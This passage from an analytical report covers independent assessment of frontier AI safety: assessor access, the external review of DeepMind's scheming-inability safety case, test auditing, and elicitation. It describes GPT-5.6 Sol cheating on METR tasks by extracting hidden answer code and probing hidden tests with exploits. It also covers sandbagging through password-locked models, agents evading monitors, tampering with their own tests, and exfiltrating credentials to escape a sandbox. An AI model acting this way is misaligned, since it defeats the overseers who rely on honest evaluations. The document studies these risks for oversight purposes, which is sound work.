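If a company's models produced 10 million transcripts in that time, this would still allow about 1,250 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every attempt they see. So a small team reading at random can refute the claim that models never attempted subversion if it happens to find an attempt, but it can't come close to verifying the claim.

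Nobody would read at random, of course. The assessors can start from transcripts that the company's monitors flagged, but then they depend on the monitors, which are part of what they are assessing. Or they can have AI agents read everything. The team that reviewed the Hugging Face break-in did this. It consisted of two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, who initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these admissions come from the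 reviewers themselves.)

One argument for small teams is that a narrow question takes fewer people to assess than a whole company, and Apollo's six people have four months to assess four claims. Like ONR's inspectors, who examine a few samples in depth, Apollo's team would probably find a recurring problem in OpenAI's training if there is one, but could easily miss an isolated event.

 Krell's own suggestion is that Anthropic should add embedded staff as its models become more capable.

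### Money, other business and secrets

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. An assessor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid offending the developer. Railway assessors have the same incentive, but they need accreditation or official recognition, which they could lose. Brundage and colleagues want similar safeguards for AI, with standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

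METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies have provided access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model. METR still depends on developers, because they can decline to invite it back. Working unpaid also doesn't settle who controls the text. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, Anthropic had an opportunity to review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final wording.

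An evaluator's other business with a company can matter more to its independence than the assessment fee. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators, as Clubic lists them, include financial and operational independence. It is hard to see how Accenture meets that requirement, since it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. However, a large consultancy does bring staff that a nonprofit can't easily match, and Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting aren't settled.

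Goodfire will help OpenAI debug training runs, an arrangement that thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If Goodfire later assessed a model it had helped to train, it would be judging its own work, and the railway regulation would disqualify it for that reason. Its help may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

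OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating that company. Such rules address individuals' conflicts of interest better than organisations', since an assessor's employer may want another contract from the company even if nobody on the team owns shares in it.

The companies reasonably worry that every outsider with access is another way for secrets to get out. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. That theft was minor, but the same attackers would presumably be more interested in an unreleased model. Working on site helps, and so does showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Neither precaution requires giving the developer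 control over the conclusions.

### The three dismissals

Shortly before the November agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. The ostensible reason, according to thezvi, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether that was justified.

The three have criticised the new terms, saying they make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. They consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and says nobody had a good answer.

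OpenAI's account of the breach and the researchers' account of the terms could both be correct. Any company that admits outsiders needs enforceable confidentiality rules. But an employee deciding whether to tell Apollo about an embarrassing incident now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over an outside collaboration, and thezvi expects this to discourage people from talking. That could seriously affect an assessment even if every dismissal was fair. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. This would help, particularly if the company also stated in writing what employees may safely tell an assessor.

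### What is in place in late 2026

METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, since METR sees both non-public information and the company's practices. OpenAI's assessors may see as much on their particular questions, but less of the company as a whole.

| Need | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models and checkpoints | Largely met, except for architecture | Partly met, for selected models and checkpoints |
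| Versions without safeguards, and fine-tuning | Probably met where Anthropic's own risk teams have them | Depends on each agreement |
| Training records and test logs | Largely met | Partly met, within agreed runs, periods and questions |
| Incidents and company practice | Largely met, and METR can publish findings on both | Mostly unmet, with no check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices |
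| Staff to question | Largely met, with employees encouraged to share information | Partly met, with approved staff only and no Slack |
| Computing power | Probably met through Anthropic's internal systems | Promised to Apollo and Transluce for independent tests |
| People and time | Partly met, with six people for a whole company | Partly met, with six people for four months at Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
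| Right to publish | Largely met, with no veto and narrow redactions | Partly met, since OpenAI can restrict supporting evidence and Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| Financial independence | Largely met, though METR relies on Anthropic for access | Mixed, with METR unpaid and Goodfire working mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Assessor chosen by someone other than the developer | Unmet | Unmet |

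## Checking the argument

An assessor with much less access than METR or Apollo Research can still examine an argument if the developer publishes it. In 2025 Google DeepMind published its case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers assessed that case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They knew safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though for some it was their first safety case. They used only published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the published review contains no reply from the company.

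The assessors used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases developed by John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review. The method aims for an "indefeasible" argument, which Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, explains as having considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change the assessment. Nobody could be sure of that for a new technology, so Barrett and colleagues use a more workable version, in which no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The assessor looks for doubts, and the developer has to answer each one or explain why it can safely stay open.

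### DeepMind's argument

Phuong and colleagues, who wrote the case, set out to show that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They begin with what a misaligned model would need:

- It would need top human-level stealth. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, and the model will be under oversight at least as strong.
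- It would also need basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. DeepMind describes the support for this as expert consensus.

They then argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks what it would need:

- It doesn't have top human-level stealth, because it did worse than people on five tests of skills such as covering its tracks. DeepMind assumes that these tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming.
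- It doesn't have basic situational awareness, because it failed eleven tests. In most of them, the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file.

If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind only has to show that one is missing:

$$\text{harm} \Rightarrow (\text{stealth} \land \text{awareness}), \qquad \neg\,\text{stealth} \lor \neg\,\text{awareness}, \qquad \therefore\ \neg\,\text{harm}$$

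The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for making it possible for critics to do that, since few public justifications for a frontier model are as explicit.

They still object to the "or", which the guidance they follow discourages. A model with only one of the abilities might cause harm, for instance if it is stealthy and its prompt contains the information it needs. They want DeepMind to show that both abilities are missing. But their objection is to the premise that harm requires both. One missing ability is enough if that premise is true, and if it is false, showing that both are missing helps only if every route to harm requires at least one of them.

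A better reason for wanting both lines of support is that one could survive if the other failed. But here they share a weakness, because a model that sandbagged could make both sets of results worthless.

### Fixing the scope

Each assessor first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. Between them, they noticed many of the main problems on this reading, and those with more experience noticed more. They credit Assurance 2.0 with bringing out the important concerns, but they had studied it the week before and there was no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the method added.

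They then asked what decision the case supported, and couldn't tell. The case seems to have played some part in the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the model card cites it. However, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and for illustration only, with no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) still calls the approach exploratory.

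Whether DeepMind meant the case as research affects how much of the criticism is fair, because the assessors applied the standards for a deployment decision. They object that the case has no hazard log, no numerical target for reducing risk and no estimate of the remaining risk. If DeepMind meant the case as research, it had little reason to publish any of these, and the objection shows only that nobody should deploy a model based on this paper alone. Objections to the reasoning apply either way.

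The main claim is also broader than the argument for it. Most of the paper is about harm through scheming, but the claim in its diagram covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. The assessors thought this was deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would stop a model that wasn't hiding anything. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes an inability argument depend on the measures around the model, and Clymer and colleagues would call that a control argument. DeepMind says very little about those measures. The objection succeeds, though DeepMind could answer it by narrowing the claim.

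Other terms were missing or vague. DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so the assessors chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" might mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case was also meant to cover immediate successors within four months, but it relies on models lacking abilities that would make them stealthier. Some of these, such as planning and understanding what other people believe, also make a model more useful, so DeepMind would spend those months trying to improve them.

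### Modelling the system

DeepMind didn't publish a description of the whole system, so the assessors drew one with eleven components. These include the language model, the software that assembles its prompts, its memory, its tools, the monitors and logs, and the people who assign its work and approve the results.

They say that DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. This seems slightly overstated, because the awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer with access to files. But most of those tests lasted a single session. An agent with memory could learn about its surroundings over weeks, from prompts and tool output. It could also split a harmful action into steps that each look innocent to a monitor.

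If so, the rest of the system could supply some of the awareness and stealth, so the model would need less of both than DeepMind assumes. This is probably the most important objection in the review, because it applies even to the narrow claim about scheming. But it remains a conjecture, since the assessors didn't test it on a real agent.

### Mapping the routes to harm

Barrett and colleagues recommend that assessors make their own list of risk pathways, the ways a system could cause harm, and then compare it with the developer's. They made their own list after reading DeepMind's paper, so it was less independent than the one Dallas asks nuclear inspectors to make. It still went well beyond DeepMind's three threats, which were sabotage of code, research and decisions.

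Some routes to harm are slow. A model that helps write internal software might loosen the scoring of a safety test, so that months later a more capable successor passes when it should fail. Staff might also hand over so much work to a model that they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a fault. This could happen even if the model is well behaved.

Other routes begin with an employee's mistake. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that has a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent finds passwords, sends them outside and sets itself up on another computer. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened three months after the review appeared, makes such a scenario hard to dismiss.

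The assessors consider stealth and awareness helpful but not necessary on these employee-error routes. That defeats the broad claim that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm, but not a claim limited to scheming, because an agent can use the access it was given without scheming.

### Setting the rigour required

Before weighing the evidence, an assessor needs to decide how strong it has to be. Barrett and colleagues used three factors from car safety: how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and how well someone could control the situation once it started.

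They gave severity the highest rating. They judged exposure to be substantial whether the model was for DeepMind or all of Google. They considered controllability uncertain because scheming is by definition hard to notice. They concluded that the case needed about as much rigour as the most critical systems in a car or an aircraft, including formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and several independent kinds of evidence.

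The rating seems reasonable for an agent with wide access to Google's software. It would be harder to defend if a few researchers were using the model in a closed sandbox, and the assessors didn't know how DeepMind was using the model. DeepMind could answer this part of the criticism by describing a smaller deployment.

### Twenty defeaters

Two assessors took one half of the argument each, questioned every claim and step, and then criticised each other's work. Assurance 2.0 requires a side-warrant, which is a reason why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one. It also requires an argument linking each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. DeepMind often attached evidence directly to a claim. For example, it didn't include a step explaining why its stealth tests resemble real scheming. Feakins and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the cyber template.

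Some defeaters rebut a claim by giving a reason to think it is false. Others undercut it by giving a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it, even if the claim is true. Developers have to reword or withdraw a rebutted claim, but an undercut claim may only need better evidence.

The review lists 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already published ten of them. Here are six, three from each side:

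| Defeater | Raised by | Does it succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| A model might have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code that its overseers can't follow | DeepMind | Yes. The case would also need evidence about coding and hacking ability |
| Commercial pressure might lead to weaker oversight of AI than of employees | DeepMind | Yes, unless DeepMind ties the case to specific controls and voids it when they lapse |
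| The human scores used for comparison are few and noisy | DeepMind | Partly. This matters a lot if the model came close to them, and much less if it was far behind |
| Experts don't agree on how much situational awareness severe harm requires | The assessors | Yes. The works DeepMind cites show at most that awareness matters and comes in degrees |
| The pass mark for the awareness tests is arbitrary | The assessors | Partly. Most pass marks are, and it matters mainly if the model scored near it |
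| There is no evidence of how well human reviewers and monitors perform | The assessors | Yes. The claim about stealth depends on their performance |

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing objections to its own safety case, but publishing an objection does not answer it. The company said the case would hold in the near future despite the objections, without estimating the risks they posed or explaining why those risks were acceptable.

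Barrett, Bloomfield and four other colleagues later reused the case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). In their scenario, an invented company wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people, and DeepMind's case could form part of the company's own safety case. They added a useful check, listing the simplifications in a case and asking whether each is true enough for the decision. For example, DeepMind's case treats stealth as something a model either has or lacks. That may be adequate when a model nearly always fails, but not when it succeeds in a third of its attempts.

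Searching a large case by hand is slow, so some researchers have AI systems propose defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 defeaters proposed for two industrial cases, which cover a car's cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. People had to review the defeaters by hand, and the researchers measured how far the reviewers agreed before trying to automate the judgement. An assessor could save time this way but would still have to decide which defeaters matter.

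### Looking for counter-examples

DeepMind's stealth premise depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In its diagram, DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" as support. The assessors found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. They therefore looked for cases where ordinary oversight had failed.

Two faulty software releases caused large losses without anyone at either company needing exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

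Knight Capital's loss shows how quickly an ordinary failure can spread, but it doesn't refute the claim, because it was less than half the assessors' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

The CrowdStrike losses exceed the threshold, and one such incident is enough to refute a literal claim that severe harm can't happen. DeepMind could reply, with some justification, that it was talking about deliberate sabotage and that this was an accident. Companies make many mistakes, most of which somebody catches, and a saboteur who needed hundreds of attempts would probably be caught too. But if an honest mistake can get past the reviewers, so can a deliberate flaw that looks like one, and an AI agent that writes thousands of changes a week would have many chances to insert one.

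The assessors mention a closer parallel only in passing. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros on enormous unauthorised positions that a trader had concealed. He acted deliberately and had to evade the bank's controls. It is debatable whether his stealth was "top human-level", which shows how badly DeepMind's term needs a definition.

The counter-examples refute the premise as DeepMind worded it. They don't show that a model with mediocre stealth could reliably cause severe harm, and they don't refute the weaker claim that ordinary oversight makes sabotage difficult.

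### Moderate and weak support

Two assessors then considered how strongly the test results supported each claim by asking whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because they thought numerical confidence would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
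| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on them | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

The support is moderate for claims about what happened in the tests and weak for the claims that matter in deployment. One reason is that nine of the eleven awareness tests are variations on noticing that a configuration file needs changing, so the assessors count about three distinct tests. A model might also fail them because it gives up easily or is bad with tools.

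The assessors found two of the five stealth tests especially informative. One required the model to tamper with something and cover its tracks, and the other required it to get forbidden content past a monitor. Poor performance on the long strategic test might reflect bad planning instead of a lack of stealth.

These are convincing reasons to distrust the inference from the tests to deployment. The grades are less reliable. The review grades two of the remaining stealth tests inconsistently, as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim in one appendix and as weak evidence against it in another. The two graders found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but said its outputs were "not directly useful".

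### Building counter-cases

A board can't tell from a list of 20 defeaters which ones should stop a release. Assessors can therefore combine the most serious ones into a counter-case, a structured argument that the developer hasn't shown the system to be safe. A counter-case doesn't have to show that harm will occur. Barrett and colleagues built three counter-cases.

One objection is to DeepMind's use of evaluations, and any branch of it would defeat the case if it were strong enough. Besides objecting that the tests are narrow, the assessors argue that nobody can tell from a model's behaviour whether it lacks an ability or chose not to use it. They also argue that safety-critical engineering often requires failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish through such tests alone. The last point is true, but it would defeat a purely test-based case for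 any model that could cause severe harm, however well the developer tested it. The objection about narrow tests is more useful because DeepMind can learn from it what to fix.

Another objection, the most persuasive of the three, is to the reliance on human oversight. AI agents can produce more work than people can check, and copies of the same model can all make the same mistake. People also come to trust an automated system and stop looking closely. One of DeepMind's own tests supports the objection, since models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. A company's trained reviewers might resist better than the people in the test, but DeepMind would need to show that.

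The remaining counter-case is that DeepMind offers evidence about the model but none about the organisation. A small update could invalidate the test results, for example, and a model used internally might tamper with the software that tests it. The assessors are right that a case for deployment should cover these points, but DeepMind may have good procedures that it didn't publish.

The assessors labelled each defeater with the claim it attacks, so another person can retrace most of their reasoning. They drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left them out of the paper to save space. A developer who wanted to dispute those counter-cases step by step would need the diagrams.

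### Leveson's objection

Barrett and colleagues approached the case by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They took this approach from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, whom *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. She objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and interpret what they find accordingly. This is confirmation bias, and Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about the Nimrod case.

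In a mailing-list thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) contrasted safety cases with rules that prescribe a specific process. A company that must follow such a process doesn't choose which information to give the regulator, so it can't leave out bad news. Another participant, Andrew Rae, summarised her further objection that regulators may adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging them.

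In reply, Peter Ladkin (2014) of the University of Bielefeld asked why the engineers who check designs in civil aerospace didn't suffer badly from the same bias. A message on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that its author saw no systematic bias among safety case assessors. But these are experienced people's impressions rather than measurements.

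The objection about confirmation bias is harder to answer for the people who write safety cases. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, but they accept this one as credible.

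Leveson seems right about the bias, but her alternative of prescribing the process isn't yet available for frontier AI. It requires someone who knows the hazards well enough to choose the process, and a badly chosen set of compulsory tests could miss the same danger at every company. Her other suggestion is easier to adopt because it only requires an assessor with the opposite aim. It is also the remedy for the imbalance of skills that Tim Kelly warned about.

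An assessor who is looking for faults is also biased. No safety case is perfect, so they will always find faults, even in a case for a harmless system. The Knight Capital example may be a small instance of this, since a neutral reader might have checked it against the threshold and dropped it. Assessors can guard against this bias by recording which of their objections failed and what evidence would answer the rest. A reply from the developer would also help. Barrett and colleagues completed only one round, and say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before going further.

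They also suggest naming the organisation, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case used for a deployment decision. The organisation is responsible for the release, and its staff may find harsh criticism easier to take if their names aren't on the case.

### What the assessor can't learn by reading

If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been much more dangerous than DeepMind thought but had produced the same test scores, DeepMind would have published the same paper and the assessors would have written the same review. Many of the assessors' objections, such as those about undefined terms and the missing hazard log, apply equally to a harmless model.

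The limit follows from the definition of hazard sensitivity. Suppose that the published scores look worrying for 30% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and that nothing else in the documents depends on the danger. Let $a_w$ be the chance that the assessor gives an adverse verdict after worrying scores, and $a_r$ the chance after reassuring ones. Then

$$H = (a_w - a_r)(0.3 - 0.1) \le 0.2$$

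$H$ can't exceed 0.2, however clever the assessor is, because all the information about the danger comes through the developer's tests. If an assessor finds fatal flaws in every case, $a_w$ and $a_r$ are both 1 and $H$ is zero.

Reading a safety case's argument can prevent a bad decision. If the review shows that the evidence is weak, a board might postpone a deployment or pay for better tests. But the review can't show whether the conclusion is correct despite the weak evidence.

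The assessors also could not find out how hard DeepMind had tried to bring out the model's abilities, whether a failed test was due to the model or to a broken tool, or whether the monitors worked. They recommend that developers let trusted assessors run tests independently, read transcripts and logs, watch the monitors in operation, and see what happens when the prompts change.

Some of this doesn't require special access. DeepMind released its tests as open source, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a public product. An outsider could have given the public version a memory and more tools, rerun the tests, and seen whether it became stealthier or more aware of its situation.

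## Checking the test evidence and running new tests

An assessor with access to the model and the test logs can audit the developer's tests, repeat some of them, or design new ones, and so learn much that DeepMind's outside reviewers couldn't. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes all three approaches and what each can miss.

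### Auditing the developer's tests

The audit should come first, because repeating a test wastes money if the test measured the wrong thing. Much of the work is comparing the safety case with the records:

- Which checkpoint did the developer test? If it trained the model further afterwards, the scores belong to a different model from the one it plans to release.
- Which tools, prompts and computing budget did the model have, how many attempts did it get, and did the developer switch off its safeguards?
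- How did the developer score each run, and how did it treat crashes, refusals and cheating?
- What did it leave out? If the case reports 200 attempts and the billing records show 260, someone needs to explain the other 60.

The assessor also has to check whether a test measures the ability that matters. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, questions about pathogens might measure general knowledge of microbiology but reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. A test with only extremely hard tasks can also mislead, because a model can score zero and still be able to help a novice with something easier.

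This kind of review takes expertise but hardly any computing power, so it is worth doing for every test the case depends on. Even a well-designed test can go wrong when someone runs it. Reviewers can often find such errors in the raw logs, but not in a description of the method.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR (2026) encountered an extreme example in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

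GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking. The estimate then depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
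|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven full-time working weeks. A safety case could quote any of the three figures without misreporting any run, and a reader who saw only passes and failures would have no reason to suspect a problem.

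Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and it had few of those to begin with. Only five of the 228 tasks in the set take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

The right way to score a run in which the model cheated depends on the developer's claim. If the claim is that the model can't do weeks of engineering unaided, an answer it got by cheating doesn't refute the claim, but doesn't support it either, since the model might have completed the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. If the claim is that the model can't get around restrictions on its environment, the cheating is the most relevant result in the test evidence. An assessor should therefore read the runs and report the score under each defensible rule. The assessor should also report how the developer looked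 for cheating, because any cheating the developer missed will count as success.

METR didn't consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That conclusion seems sensible, but METR's own test did little to support it.

### When to repeat a test and when to design one

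Repeating a test shows whether the developer's result was an accident of how it ran the test. The assessor may find that the scoring has a bug, or that a small change in the prompt changes the score a lot. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. If a model falls just short of the developer's threshold for automating AI research, rerunning those tests is probably worth the money. The assessor needs nearly the same version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which developers can't always supply.

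Outside assessors sometimes lack the resources to repeat a developer's tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders had the infrastructure to do the same, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the fine-tuning process in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others.

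This was a reasonable use of the reviewers' time, but they depended on the developer's own runs, as DeepMind's reviewers did. If the fine-tuning had failed without an obvious error, they could have detected it only if the material OpenAI showed them contained some sign of the failure. In a case like this, an assessor might ask to repeat one small part of the fine-tuning, which would at least show that the process works as described.

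Running new tests is the only one of the three jobs that can produce evidence about a danger the developer never tested for. It is worth doing when the assessor's own list of threats includes one that no existing test covers, or when all the developer's tests share a weakness. It can also be worth using a different method on the same question, as Sizewell B's independent testers did, because two methods are less likely to produce the same error. The usual obstacle is finding qualified people. The Frontier Model Forum says that few experts know both the subject and how to get the best out of a model.

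A new test can be simple. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a version of the model that answers even harmful requests and asked them to try their own scenarios. The experts then rated how much its guidance would help an expert or a novice. Such ratings are subjective, but the experts could follow up on an unexpectedly good answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks that checking the developer's work may be enough when a model is far from any dangerous threshold. But the evidence that a model is far from a threshold usually comes from the developer's own tests. A small independent test can guard against a large error in that evidence, even for a model that looks harmless.

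### How many failed attempts are enough

Suppose that a model fails every attempt at a dangerous task. If it really succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Software engineers use the same expression for a program that handles $n$ demands without a fault, as in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), though here the event to rule out is the model's success. To rule out a success rate above $p$ with confidence $C$, the assessor needs enough attempts to bring that chance down to $1-C$ or less:

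$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, a long run on its hacking tasks cost about $10 on average. At that price, the sums look like this:

| Success rate to rule out | Confidence | Attempts with no success | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 95% | 299 | $3,000 |
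| Above 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 | $30,000 |
| Above 0.01% | 99% | 46,050 | $460,000 |

A large AI company can afford even the number of attempts in the last row, at least when a computer can do the scoring. If a biologist has to spend an afternoon marking each attempt, even 299 attempts is a lot.

The assessor should choose $p$ by considering how often an attacker could try. A 1% success rate sounds low, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success:

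$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Repeated attempts at the same task also aren't independent evidence about other tasks. Suppose the assessor makes 30 attempts at each of ten tasks and sees no success. If the model either can or can't do a given task, those 300 attempts amount to little more than ten observations. Failure on all ten tasks is still consistent with the model being able to do up to about 26% of such tasks. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

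If the model does succeed once, the developer may retrain it to remove the behaviour and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an argument by Littlewood and Wright that for safety-critical software it is more cautious to keep the earlier failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. By that standard, a developer that wanted to rule out a success rate above 1% would need a total of 473 attempts with only one success, instead of 299 with none.

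The formula also assumes that the tests resemble what the system will face in use. Reactor engineers can draw test demands at random from a profile of the faults a protection system is likely to face. Nobody has a comparable profile of what attackers will ask a new AI model to do, so 46,050 failures on one set of hacking exercises may reveal very little about a different kind of attack.

It also assumes that the model was trying to succeed and had enough time and the right tools. Running 46,050 trials instead of 299 won't help if the testers didn't provide that time and those tools, or if the model is failing on purpose, since it can do so in every trial.

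### Weak elicitation

A tight token budget can greatly reduce a model's measured capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task on short hacking exercises. With the larger budget, the length of task at which the best models succeed 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished until AISI allowed it at least 30 million tokens.

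*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical study behind this work, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks using deliberately simple methods. The models had larger budgets, could replace earlier work with a summary when they ran out of room, and could resubmit answers. Newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may underestimate each new generation by more than it did the last.

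More computing power doesn't always improve results. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet doubling its budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. That doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's finding that each doubling raised success rates by roughly the same amount, since going from 2.5 million to 50 million takes more than four doublings. But some models may be stuck, and an assessor can't tell which ones are without trying a much larger budget.

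The assessor should plot the score against the budget and keep raising the budget until the curve flattens. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and a safety case shouldn't treat it as the model's limit. The same applies if better tools, prompts or fine-tuning are still raising the score when testing ends.

It is hard to decide whether to tell the model when an answer is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues tested models with and without this feedback. Feedback seems fair in a hacking test, because a real attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked. It is less realistic in a biology test, because finding out whether an answer is right may take weeks in a laboratory.

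A low budget is sometimes justified. AISI kept its 2.5 million cap in one series of tests because without it the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The cap was useful for comparing models over time, but a developer would be misusing the resulting figures if it quoted them as the models' limits. Tests can also overstate the danger. For example, AISI notes that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones.

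### Sandbagging

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a contest at AISI to test whether an assessor could recognise a model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as using double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five had been trained.

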